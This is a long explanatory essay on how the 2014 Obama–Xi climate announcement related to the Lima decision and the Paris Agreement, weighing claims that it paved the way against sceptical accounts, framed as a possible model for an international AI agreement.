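# The 2014 US–China climate announcement as a model for an AI agreement

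## What the United States and China announced in 2014, and what Paris agreed

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping issued a short joint announcement on climate change in Beijing on 12 November 2014. Each president set out what his country intended to do about its greenhouse gas emissions after 2020. At the time, the two countries produced over a third of the world's emissions, according to a White House fact sheet released the same day, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014). They had been opponents in the UN climate talks for most of two decades. Thirteen months after the announcement, nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement, under which rich and poor states alike put forward climate targets.

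Because of that sequence, people who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence often cite the announcement as a precedent. They reason that if the two leading rivals can agree, the rest of the world may follow. How far the precedent applies depends on what the two presidents promised and what kind of agreement Paris was.

### The Climate Convention and the firewall

Nearly all states negotiate on climate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), or Climate Convention. Governments concluded it in May 1992, and it came into force in March 1994. Its parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The Convention's goal is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, but it contains very little about how much any particular country may emit.

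The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) includes a principle of fairness. Under Article 3, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, all states are to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. The preamble, as published by the United Nations (1992), gives two reasons: most past and current emissions came from developed countries, and emissions per person in developing countries were still low.

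In the 1990s governments used a list to decide how unequal the duties should be. Annex I of the Convention names the industrialised countries, roughly the members of the OECD (the club of rich economies), the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate emissions limits for the Annex I countries and, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded, to introduce no new commitments for anybody else. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. These targets averaged five per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*. China, India, Brazil and South Korea had no targets. This division became known as the firewall.

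Kyoto's firewall had no end date. Todd Stern, who worked on Kyoto in the Clinton White House and later became Obama's climate envoy, contrasted it with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in an interview for the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast (*Todd Stern*, 2019). Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries took on much the same obligations as developed ones after a ten-year grace period. Under Kyoto, a country could industrialise, or even become the world's largest emitter, and remain exempt. China passed the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

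### From Byrd–Hagel to Durban

American senators objected to the firewall before Kyoto was finished. In July 1997 the U.S. Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its two lead sponsors, by 95 votes to 0, according to ProPublica's record. The senators resolved that the United States should not sign a climate agreement with new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. They also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

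The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so the unanimous vote was a sign that the Senate was unlikely to approve Kyoto. Stern called Kyoto "dead on arrival" in the United States, and George W. Bush pulled out of it within months of taking office. Stern blamed this only partly on the firewall. He said that many senators opposed any climate agreement, and that the exemption for China mainly made Kyoto hard to defend for those who might otherwise have voted for it.

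The result was a treaty that covered, by Stern's estimate, about a quarter of global emissions. The United States would not accept binding targets that did not apply to China, and China would not give up the exemption it shared with other developing countries. An attempt to resolve this disagreement at Copenhagen in 2009 ended without a treaty.

Governments tried again at Durban in December 2011. They agreed to another phase of Kyoto and opened talks on a successor, according to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Durban, South Africa* (2011). The successor was to be "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", wording loose enough for everyone to accept. Importantly, it would also be "applicable to all Parties", according to the full sentence reproduced by Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks from the developing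 countries' side. Negotiators had until 2015 to finish the agreement, which would take effect from 2020.

That mandate ended the presumption that only Annex I countries would be covered, but it did not settle what each country would have to do, and those obligations could still differ widely. According to Third World Network, the American delegation at Durban had opposed any reference to equity or to common but differentiated responsibilities in the decision. The United States and China therefore continued to disagree over the firewall in the new negotiation.

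### Nine months of secret talks

By the start of 2014 the two governments had some experience working together on climate. They had set up a joint working group the year before, and at Sunnylands, in California, Obama and Xi had agreed to act on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of potent greenhouse gases used in air conditioning. In January 2014 the Secretary of State, John Kerry, called Stern to his office and asked what should come next. Someone on Stern's staff suggested that the two presidents jointly announce their targets for Paris when they met in Beijing that November, around the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Stern liked the idea but doubted that the Chinese would agree, because appearing beside the Americans might hurt their standing with the other developing countries in their bloc.

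In February Stern put the proposal to Xie Zhenhua, his counterpart and a vice chairman of China's main economic planning agency. According to the journalist Jeff Goodell's reconstruction in *How a deal was sealed*, Stern argued that a sufficiently ambitious deal would build momentum for Paris. Kerry then raised the proposal with Xi and other leaders in Beijing. The public saw only a statement of 15 February, released by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014), in which the two governments promised to share information about their plans for after 2020. They kept secret that they might announce those plans together.

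John Podesta, Stern's boss in the Clinton years, had returned to the White House to run climate policy for Obama. He said the Chinese were interested but "not eager to pursue it", and thought Obama would have to get personally involved to make progress. Obama wrote to Xi in March and raised the idea in person at The Hague later that month. Officials told reporters afterwards that Xi was noncommittal (The Irrawaddy, 2014).

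The Americans also had to show that they could meet a target. Congress was not going to pass a climate law, so any target would rest on regulation. In June the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would cut emissions from power plants by 30 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030. This gave Stern and Podesta a concrete policy to cite. When they went to Beijing a few weeks later, Chinese officials told them that a deal might be possible, though not until 2015. The Americans wanted it sooner, because an earlier announcement would give them more influence over the Paris talks. Obama sent a second letter in early September, this one mostly about the announcement. Later that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli met him in New York and told him that Xi had decided to go ahead with the announcement in Beijing.

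The Chinese did not propose numbers until the last week of October, when they offered to peak their carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. The Americans asked for an earlier date and learned that the Standing Committee, the inner circle of the Communist Party's leadership, had already approved the 2030 date.

Two problems remained. The American team expected critics to say the deal let China pollute for another sixteen years, so it wanted China to publish an internal goal for non-fossil energy. The Chinese team hesitated, and the Americans could not accept the wording it wanted on the separate obligations of developed and developing countries. Podesta and Stern flew home without an agreement. According to Goodell, the two teams settled both problems by email and telephone, finishing the day before the summit. China would publish the energy goal and promise to try to peak its emissions early, and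 the text would keep a distinction between developed and developing countries.

It is hard to judge how close the deal came to failing. Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014) reports that the two sides were still bargaining over China's targets the day before Obama left Washington, and were unsure until shortly before take-off whether they would make a joint announcement. The officials quoted in The Irrawaddy said the deal was largely final before Obama landed. These accounts all come from the American side, which had some reason to present the deal as its own initiative, saved at the last minute. None explains why China's answer changed from "not until 2015" in July to yes in September, which is probably the most interesting question about the negotiation.

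The talks, which Stern called "essentially a secret negotiation" in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*, lasted about nine months and never leaked. He has also said that neither president would want to stand next to a target that looked weak, so each government had to be comfortable with what the other proposed. Each country's target therefore depended on the other's during the talks, but no longer did once the presidents had announced them.

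### The terms

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) has eight numbered paragraphs, and the targets take up part of one. There are three of them:

- The United States "intends to achieve" an economy-wide cut in emissions of 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level in 2025, and to make best efforts to reach 28 per cent.
- China intends its carbon dioxide emissions to peak "around 2030", and promises its best efforts to get there sooner.
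- China also intends to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its primary energy consumption to around 20 per cent by 2030.

The wording is looser than much of the news coverage suggested. The peak is to come "around" 2030, where many reports said "by". The 20 per cent is a share of primary energy, which means all the energy a country uses, including fuel for vehicles, heating and industry as well as electricity. Nuclear power counts towards it, along with wind, solar and hydropower. Stern recalled in 2019 that China's main measure had been the energy intensity of its economy, but the 2014 text gives no figure for this. China's target for carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of GDP, appeared in the next joint statement.

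The American target is an absolute cut of about a quarter from 2005 emissions, which fixes how many tonnes are allowed in 2025. It covers greenhouse gases in general. China's target covers only carbon dioxide and sets a date for emissions to peak but no level, so China could meet it with a high peak or a low one. Stern defended this asymmetry by arguing that a mature economy can talk sensibly about net reductions, while one growing at nine or ten per cent a year cannot make them without upheaval. Such a country can still cut emissions against what they would otherwise have been, he argued, and "that can be just as hard".

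The White House said the American target would require doubling the pace of emissions cuts, from 1.2 per cent a year up to 2020 to between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent a year afterwards. Those figures follow from Obama's earlier goal of 17 per cent below 2005 by 2020, because emissions have to fall about that fast to get from 83 per cent of the 2005 level to 72 or 74 per cent in five years. The White House estimated that China's energy goal would take 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity, close to the entire generating capacity of the United States at the time. In the same fact sheet, the American government said it expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 anyway, which suggests that the peaking date was less demanding than the energy goal.

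China accepted for the first time that its emissions would have to stop growing, but it did not promise to reduce them by any given date. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the pact the most one-sided deal since the sale of Manhattan. That description ignores the energy goal, which would keep China building for the whole sixteen years.

The announcement did not legally bind either country. Both countries state only what they "intend" to do, there is no penalty for missing a target, and neither target lapses if the other country misses its own. Each country chose its own pledge, and they announced the two together. Because the pledges took this form, Obama did not need the approval of Congress. The Byrd–Hagel conditions did not apply either, because they concerned agreements that mandate emissions cuts. If they had applied, the announcement would arguably have failed them, because the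 American deadline was 2025 and the Chinese one 2030.

The rest of the text is mostly about cooperation on technology, including a carbon storage project in China, but its second paragraph mattered to the wider talks. In it, the presidents repeated the Durban formula and committed themselves to an agreement reflecting common but differentiated responsibilities, adding the words "in light of different national circumstances". China kept the principle, and the United States got a qualification that ties a country's duties to its situation, which can change. The Annex I list had tied them to conditions in 1992.

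The presidents also wrote that they hoped to "inject momentum into the global climate negotiations" and to see other countries announce their own plans, preferably by the first quarter of 2015. The 2013 Warsaw COP had already set that date for states ready to submit an "intended nationally determined contribution", the UN's term for a climate target that a state chooses for itself.

### The statements of 2015 and 2016

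Two more joint statements followed. The first, the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), came during Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, about two months before the Paris conference, and gave more detail on what the agreement should contain. It said that differences between countries should appear "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner", meaning issue by issue rather than through a single division between countries throughout the agreement. The two presidents called for a stronger system of reporting and review, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. They also encouraged countries to write mid-century low-carbon strategies, and repeated the developed countries' goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing ones by 2020.

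Each government added measures at home. The United States had by then finalised the Clean Power Plan, with a slightly deeper cut of 32 per cent. China planned to start a national emissions trading system in 2017 and to lower its carbon intensity by 60 to 65 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030. It also promised 20 billion yuan to help other developing countries with climate change, although the Convention did not require it to.

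All this did not make Paris a formality. Stern remembered still wrestling with the Chinese delegation two days before the end.

The third statement, the *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2016), came on 31 March, after the Paris Agreement had been adopted. The two presidents announced that both countries would sign the agreement on 22 April and take steps to join it as early as possible that year, and they urged others to do the same. Both countries formally joined on 3 September 2016, the day the White House published a list of the *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016).

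### The design of the Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. Its text, annexed to the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Paris Agreement* (2015), sets a common goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement has no formula for dividing that goal among countries. Each party decides its own nationally determined contribution (called an "intended" contribution until the state joins) and submits it to the Convention.

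The Paris Agreement's binding obligations are mostly procedural. A party must submit a contribution, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on its emissions and progress under a common system in which technical experts review the reports. It has no legal duty to meet its target. A committee examines compliance, but its role is to help parties comply, and it cannot punish them. This arrangement, in which states set their own targets and account for them under shared rules, is called pledge and review. It is nearly the reverse of the Kyoto Protocol, under which governments negotiated legally binding targets.

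States that choose their own contributions may choose to do too little. The Agreement therefore requires each party to submit a new contribution every five years, which is meant to go beyond the last one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". The parties also take stock together every five years, beginning in 2023, of how far their combined efforts fall short of the temperature goal. Each state decides whether to respond to a shortfall.

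The Paris Agreement removes the firewall in the sense that it has no Annex I and every party has to submit a target. It still differentiates between countries, but less strictly. Developed countries should set economy-wide targets for absolute cuts, as the United States did in 2014, while developing countries are encouraged to move towards such targets over time. Developed countries also still have the duty to provide finance. The agreement keeps the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, with the qualification about national circumstances from the joint announcement.

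The Paris Agreement could enter into force only once at least 55 countries had joined and together accounted for at least 55 per cent of global emissions (Volcovici, *U.S., China to sign climate accord this month*, Reuters). Neither many small states nor a few large ones could therefore bring it into force alone. The United States and China together produced over a third of global emissions, which was well over half of what the second condition required. Had both stayed out, countries responsible for most of the remaining emissions would have had to join instead. The Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, after Obama had brought the United States into it on his own authority, without a Senate vote.

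## The view that the announcement opened the way to Paris

In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Todd Stern said he had always thought the joint announcement was "the single most important event" in pushing the Paris Agreement forward. Eckersley notes in *Rethinking leadership* that commentators commonly single out the announcement as a "game changer", though the study itself reaches a less enthusiastic judgement.

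Kelly Sims Gallagher, a professor at Tufts University, advised Stern's office on China from June 2014 and sat on the American negotiating team. She went further and told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that as a result of the announcement "the whole world came together a year later" and agreed on Paris. She and Xuan Xiaowei of the Development Research Center, a think tank under China's State Council, wrote *Titans of the Climate*, a book about how the two countries make climate policy. The summary published with John Holdren's *Foreword* (2019) to the book describes the 2014 pledges as "paving the way for the Paris Agreement".

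The two governments have made similar claims. Obama and Xi wrote in the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* of September 2015 that their announcement had marked "a new era of multilateral climate diplomacy". A year later the White House called the two countries' leadership "a major contributor" to Paris, but this is a weaker claim than Stern's because it credited everything they had done together since 2013.

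Most of these people helped make the announcement, so they are likely to think well of it. They seldom explain how a statement by two countries could influence nearly two hundred. Their accounts suggest six mechanisms, two of which are well supported by documents. A phrase from the announcement reappears in the Paris text, and a UN table of emissions shows how much it mattered that the two countries joined early. The use of different kinds of target within one system is also on record, but the idea is older than the announcement. The other three mechanisms are greater confidence, pressure on other countries and the end of each side's excuse, and the evidence for them is mostly what participants said afterwards.

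### Confidence

Governments did not expect much of the Paris round. Stern said they had been trying since 1995 to add something concrete to the Climate Convention, with one disappointment after another, and were unsure whether this attempt would go any better. Preparing a national target takes work and makes enemies at home, so a government that expects the talks to fail has little reason to prepare one.

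In this view, the announcement raised expectations because it came from the two countries that had done most to block each other. One Obama adviser, in *Climate change*, an oral history of the administration's climate policy, called them the captains of opposing teams. John Kerry said in the same history that when the two presidents announced their targets, every other country knew, "Wow, something serious is happening." The secrecy of the talks probably helped, since hardly anyone had expected the announcement.

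The yearly UN climate conference opened in Lima on 1 December 2014, less than three weeks after the US–China announcement. Delegates arrived in good spirits, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–14 December 2014* (2014), and the UN's climate chief, Christiana Figueres, spoke of "unprecedented optimism". But the Bulletin also credits other events for the mood. The European Union had announced a target, the UN Secretary-General had held a climate summit, and the new Green Climate Fund was collecting its first pledges, which passed $10 billion during the conference. The optimism did little for the negotiations. The Bulletin reported that "too little time had passed" for these events to change countries' positions much.

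Elliot Diringer (2014) of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American policy group, gave a similar account in his *statement on the conclusion of COP 20 in Lima*. He thought one could sense the outlines of a Paris deal in the corridors, but said that countries in the negotiating room found it hard to change their approach.

Confidence may well have grown over the following year, but that would be hard to detect and even harder to separate from the effects of the other good news of that autumn. Gallagher herself was more careful in an interview with Heather Stephenson, *Climate change in the balance* (2019), calling the example set by the two countries "one of the reasons" Paris was less difficult than earlier talks.

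### A phrase that travelled

The announcement's effect on the wording of the Paris Agreement is much easier to trace. At Lima, governments had to adopt a decision to launch the drafting of the new agreement, but they deadlocked over the firewall. The chairs of the talks produced a draft that did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities. On Friday 12 December, the last scheduled day, Malaysia called the omission a "red line" on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China. Many other developing countries also rejected the draft. Peru's environment minister, Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, who was presiding, then consulted the blocs until late on Saturday night, and governments adopted a revised decision early on Sunday.

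The third paragraph of that decision restored the principle, using a sentence from the announcement. In the White House text of the announcement, the presidents are committed to "an ambitious 2015 agreement". In the Lima decision, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2015), governments commit themselves to "an ambitious agreement in 2015". The next eighteen words are identical in the two texts. They name the principle and add a qualification, which governments then carried over into the Paris Agreement:

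| Text | What is to reflect the principle | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Convention, Article 3 (1992) | States' efforts to protect the climate | None |
| Joint announcement, paragraph 2 (12 November 2014) | The agreement due in 2015 | "in light of different national circumstances" |
| Lima decision, paragraph 3 (14 December 2014) | The agreement due in 2015 | "in light of different national circumstances" |
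| Paris Agreement, Article 2.2 (12 December 2015) | The way states carry out the whole agreement | "in the light of different national circumstances" |
| Paris Agreement, Article 4.3 (12 December 2015) | Each party's successive contributions | "in the light of different national circumstances" |

Observers with different sympathies noticed the borrowing at the time. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin called the Lima wording "a near-verbatim citation" of the announcement. Writing for Third World Network, Raman and Bose pointed out in *'Common but differentiated responsibilities' principle restored in COP 20 decision* (2014) that the United States had agreed to the same language a month earlier. Common Dreams' *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (2015) also says that the phrase which broke the deadlock was "copied and pasted" from the accord. It complains that the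 phrase gave developing countries a face-saving retreat from their demand that rich countries bear the burden. The article is useful evidence because a critic of the outcome had no reason to flatter the two presidents.

The phrase worked because each side could claim it as a success. Malaysia told the closing session that the principle "has been restored". Climate Home News reported that Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, who was to preside in Paris, called the new wording "dramatic, new and very useful" because it moved the talks away from a simple division between developed and developing countries. The Bulletin's writers thought it opened the door to a "subjective interpretation" of who owed what. Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement supports their reading, since it applies the principle to targets that the parties write for themselves, so each state largely judges what its own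 circumstances require.

China had already accepted these words, which presumably also helped. Its partners in the bloc could hardly call them a betrayal, and the United States could not object to words its own president had approved.

This is the best evidence that the announcement shaped the Paris Agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement depended on the announcement. The American delegation was already arguing at Lima that duties should vary with national circumstances, and tired negotiators might have found another wording. The phrase also didn't settle the underlying dispute. Malaysia still complained that the Lima decision didn't mention the Convention's article on the separate commitments of developed and developing countries, and gave no yearly figures for the finance that developed countries would provide.

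### Different targets in one system

Kyoto had offered countries only a binding limit or no target at all. The joint announcement listed an absolute American cut and a Chinese peaking date together, as targets of the same kind. According to an Obama adviser in the oral history, the message was that nobody would dictate targets from above, but "we're both going to do something". A developing country could therefore take on a target without accepting a rich country's obligations.

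The targets that countries filed in 2015 vary in this way. According to *Climate pledges* (2015), a news report on the first filings, Switzerland promised to halve its emissions from the 1990 level by 2030. Mexico promised that its emissions would peak in 2026 and that its greenhouse gases would be 22 per cent lower by 2030 than on current trends. India later offered to lower its emissions per unit of GDP. The Lima decision allowed the poorest countries and small island states to describe "strategies, plans and actions" instead of giving a number. It also suggested that each country explain why it considered its contribution fair and ambitious "in light of its national circumstances", which is the second appearance of the announcement's idea in the decision.

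A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Challenges US climate policy* said the principle behind this arrangement is that a country gets flexibility because of its actual capacity, and no longer because of its status as a developing country.

Crediting the announcement is difficult because the two presidents did not invent this approach. Gallagher said that governments had turned to nationally determined targets after the failure at Copenhagen in 2009, and that she and her colleagues often returned to this principle while negotiating with the Chinese. A year before the announcement, the Warsaw conference had invited all countries to prepare such targets. But nobody knew until November 2014 whether China would use the system to limit its total emissions. The announcement showed that it would, and that the United States would present its own target alongside a very different Chinese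 one. I would call the announcement an important demonstration of an existing approach.

The Lima decision only lists information that countries "may include" with their targets, and the Bulletin expected this to make the contributions hard to compare or add up.

### Pressure on other countries

Gallagher described a "virtuous cycle" in which other governments saw the two largest emitters act and said, "If they can do it, we can do it." If that happened, the effect might be visible in the order in which countries filed their targets.

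Switzerland was the first country to submit its climate plan, in February 2015, according to Alex Pashley's *Almost 150 countries covering 90% of world carbon pollution submit timely plans*. The European Union, Norway, Mexico, Russia and the United States followed by about the end of March, the date the Warsaw conference had suggested. China submitted its plan on 30 June and India at the start of October.

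The announcement cannot explain the European target, because EU leaders approved that target in October 2014, before the announcement. Mexico's pledge is more likely to have been influenced by it. Mexico was the first developing country to file, and it did so alongside a joint statement on climate cooperation with the United States, which looks like the Beijing method on a smaller scale. But Mexico had already passed a climate law in 2012 and needed little persuading. Russia said that its final decision would depend on what the "major emitters" promised, so at least one government openly tied its pledge to those of others.

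Most countries filed much later. NewClimate Institute's *Submitted climate change proposals (INDCs) cover over 85% of global emissions* (2015) counted 29 submissions by September, covering 56 countries because one was on behalf of the EU's 28 members. By the end of 1 October, 146 countries had filed. About ninety therefore seem to have filed in the last few weeks before the UN's deadline for inclusion in its report to the Paris conference. That deadline explains the rush better than an announcement made eleven months earlier. The announcement may still have led some governments to promise more than they otherwise would have, but filing dates cannot show whether it did.

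Pressure would have mattered most on India, the next large developing emitter, which China's move had left exposed to it. When Obama visited New Delhi in January 2015, a journalist asked Prime Minister Narendra Modi about this pressure. India Environment Portal's *US-India bonhomie missing on climate change* quotes his reply that the US–China agreement "does not impose any pressure on us". He said the pressure he felt came from climate change itself and from concern for future generations, according to NRDC's *India Green News* (2015). Scientific American reported that India offered no new emissions target during the visit.

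A prime minister would probably deny being under foreign pressure whether or not he felt any, so Modi's answer proves little. Still, India waited another eight months to announce its target, which put no ceiling on its total emissions.

### The end of an excuse

Gallagher said that before 2014 some people described the two countries as having a "suicide pact", with each using the other as an excuse for doing nothing. C2ES's *The enduring power of US-China climate leadership* makes the same point. Once both had announced targets, neither could use that excuse as easily. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *China and US commit strengthened domestic and international climate actions* that the two countries' commitments took away their opponents' leading argument, "that we shouldn't act because China isn't".

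The announcement did not end opposition in American politics. Mitch McConnell, about to become the Senate's majority leader, called the deal an "unrealistic plan" on the day it was announced, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). Critics who had complained that China was doing nothing now said it was doing too little, too late. Obama could go ahead because his target did not need their votes.

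The excuse that the other country was not acting could also come back. By 2019 the Trump administration was undoing Obama's climate rules, and Gallagher expected Xi to face questions at home about why China should close coal mines and steel mills if the United States was not acting. The claim holds up best for the two governments' own negotiators in the year before Paris. Both presidents were then publicly committed to an agreement, so neither delegation could tell the conference that the other country had refused to act.

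### Entry into force

The UN fixed each country's share of emissions for the 55 per cent entry-into-force threshold in the UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* (2015). China had 20.09 per cent and the United States 17.89 per cent, or 37.98 per cent together. All other parties had 62.02 per cent. The table below shows how much they would have had to contribute to reach the threshold, depending on which of the two joined.

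| Who joins | Their share (%) | Still needed from other parties (percentage points) | As a proportion of other parties' emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 55.00 | 89% |
| United States only | 17.89 | 37.11 | 60% |
| China only | 20.09 | 34.91 | 56% |
| Both | 37.98 | 17.02 | 27% |

Neither China nor the United States could have blocked the Paris Agreement alone. If both had stayed out, however, any country or group with slightly more than 7 per cent of emissions could have kept it from taking effect. Russia had 7.53 per cent, and without it the remaining countries had 54.49 per cent, just short of the threshold. Russia did not join until October 2019, so if it had kept to that date, the agreement could not have taken effect for almost three more years.

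These figures are rough. China's are for 2005, India's for 2000 and the United States' for 2013, and the UNFCCC warns that the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions. But they were the figures used for legal purposes, so the calculation is still valid.

China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement in early September 2016, and on 5 October enough other countries had joined to meet the threshold for it to take effect, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* status page. The agreement therefore took effect on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the American presidential election.

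The timing affected how soon the United States could leave. A party may give notice only after three years in the agreement and must then wait another year, so the earliest possible American exit was 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, as Gallagher pointed out. The United States left on that day and rejoined under Joe Biden about three months later.

Governments had already adopted the Paris text when the United States and China jointly decided to join the agreement. That decision shows that the two countries could speed up an agreement and make it harder to abandon. It is weaker evidence of whether the 2014 announcement produced the agreement.

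### The same method with HFCs

Obama and Xi had already tried something similar with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that manufacturers had adopted to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 2009 several countries, including the United States, proposed phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, but China, India and others resisted. At Sunnylands in June 2013, Obama and Xi agreed to work together on using the Protocol to phase them down.

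They repeated the commitment over the next three years, including in the White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). India agreed during Obama's January 2015 visit to discuss ways of phasing the gases down, even as Modi denied any pressure over emissions. In September 2016 the United States and China promised to work for an amendment that year, with an early date for developing countries to freeze their use of HFCs and more money to help them.

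The parties to the Protocol adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, that October. Developed countries were to begin cuts in 2019. China and most other developing countries were to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024, while India and a few others had until 2028. As with Paris, the two main antagonists reached an understanding first, a worldwide agreement followed, and countries got different obligations within a single system.

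The second case makes it less likely that the sequence before Paris was a coincidence, but it was an easier case. The Montreal Protocol had no firewall to remove, and it already had a fund to help developing countries meet their obligations. It also dealt with a small group of manufactured gases, for which industry was developing substitutes, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of an economy. Even the American Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

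## The view that Paris rested mainly on other causes

By the time Obama and Xi announced their targets in Beijing, governments had agreed that each country would choose its own target and had set a date for publishing it. Sceptics therefore treat the announcement as a prominent early use of a system that already existed. They point out that China's negotiators returned to their old position within weeks, and that other countries shaped much of what happened in Paris. Some also argue that neither pledge made its country do much about emissions that it would not have done anyway.

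### Self-chosen targets before the announcement

American negotiators sent the Climate Convention their ideas for a new agreement on 11 March 2013, twenty months before the announcement. They proposed that countries "define their own mitigation contributions" according to their circumstances and capacity. Eckersley reports that they reasoned that a government understands its own situation best and is more likely to join an agreement if it has designed its own part. They also found it "hard to imagine agreement on any formula" for imposing targets, in a passage that the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2013) reprinted.

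Susan Biniaz, who was the State Department's lead climate lawyer, explained in *Climate Change Negotiations* (2016) how her team tried to discourage governments from choosing easy targets. Governments would choose their own targets but publish them early, and the team hoped they would make a better effort if everyone could examine those targets well before the conference. On her account, the joint announcement applied a method that the Americans had already persuaded others to adopt.

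The United States made a second submission before the Warsaw conference in November 2013. It now wanted a short agreement that mixed binding and non-binding rules and kept the targets outside the text. The Hindu reported that it also wanted an assurance that nobody would review the targets if, taken together, they proved too weak to keep warming below 2°C. The European Union instead wanted a scientific review of the proposed targets, followed by legally binding commitments. Eckersley compared these submissions with the final text and found that the main American proposals all survived into the Paris Agreement, while the EU had to give up its binding targets.

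Governments accepted the idea at Warsaw after a long dispute over the word "commitments". The draft decision invited all parties to prepare "nationally determined commitments". China's negotiator, Su Wei, objected that only developed countries had commitments, while developing countries would enhance their "actions". Todd Stern replied that he was astonished, and that China was in a "Bali time warp", a reference to the talks launched in Bali in 2007, which had kept the old division. According to Raman's *Fight over developed-developing country differentiation in 2015 'agreement'*, the chairs allowed a break of about an hour after a Venezuelan minister protested that delegates had worked for more than thirty hours without sleep. India's negotiator then read out a new text, in which "contributions" replaced "commitments", "without prejudice to the legal nature of the contributions". The parties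 adopted it to applause.

The sceptics are right that the form of the Paris targets was in place almost a year before the announcement. But everyone could accept the word "contributions" because nobody had to agree on what it meant. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–23 November 2013* (2013) says the late amendment left open both the legal force of the new agreement and how countries' duties would differ. It also says the Warsaw results gave "little reason for high hopes". China had agreed to submit a contribution, but this did not have to be a limit on its total emissions. Stern told the meeting that Su's remarks suggested China would take on no new commitments.

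The sceptics can also weaken the best evidence for the announcement's influence, the phrase about national circumstances that passed from Beijing to Lima to Paris. Both halves of the phrase were already American positions. The March 2013 submission had tied targets to "national circumstances". The United States' *U.S. Submission on Elements of the 2015 Agreement* (2014), dated 12 February, said there was "no question" that common but differentiated responsibilities continued to apply. It rejected groupings that dated from 1992 and proposed differentiating along "a broad continuum of all Parties", a passage quoted in India Environment Portal's *Quick comments*. The announcement added China's consent to the combination, which was a smaller contribution than inventing the compromise but one the Americans could not make alone.

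### China's return to its bloc

The optimism at the start of the Lima conference did not last. According to The Diplomat's *Lima Climate Change Optimism Returns to Earth* (2014), the old divisions between developed and developing countries largely remained.

China was on the developing countries' side of that division. Its bloc, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, had formed in 2012 and included India, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. The bloc insisted in Lima that the new agreement respect the Convention's "bifurcation" into Annex I countries and everyone else (Third World Network, 2014). The sentence from the announcement thus entered the Lima decision partly as a concession to defenders of the firewall, including China.

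The Wuppertal Institute's *Lima Climate Report* (2014) observed that the usual roles were in some way reversed before the conference, with the EU adopting modest policies while the United States and China moved ahead. For China, the reversal was brief. Eckersley notes that when China filed its target in June 2015, it still defended a strict division between developed and developing countries on legal force, reporting and the content of targets. She attributes this partly to loyalty to the developing-country bloc and partly to the fact that Chinese negotiators have traditionally had less freedom than Americans to seek changes to their instructions. In her account, the delegation began to help broker compromises only in the last days of the Paris conference.

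This is good evidence that the announcement did not turn China into a leader of the talks. It is weaker evidence that the announcement had no effect, because China never withdrew the pledge itself and repeated it in the June filing.

### Who shaped the last days in Paris

The United States and China did little to bring about the best-known number in the Paris Agreement, the 1.5°C limit, which neither had proposed at the outset. It was the main demand of the High Ambition Coalition, which brought together the EU's 28 members and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had the idea for the coalition and led it with the EU. The United States joined a week into the conference, and Eckersley lists China among the last major emitters to join. She suggests that the promise to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C made it easier for small island states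 to accept an agreement that let the large emitters set their own targets.

Money also mattered. Eckersley cites Pauw and colleagues' count of 110 developing countries that made the targets they filed in 2015 conditional on adequate financial support. The United States had pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, and China had pledged slightly more through a fund of its own. The larger promise of $100 billion a year predated the announcement and came from developed countries as a group.

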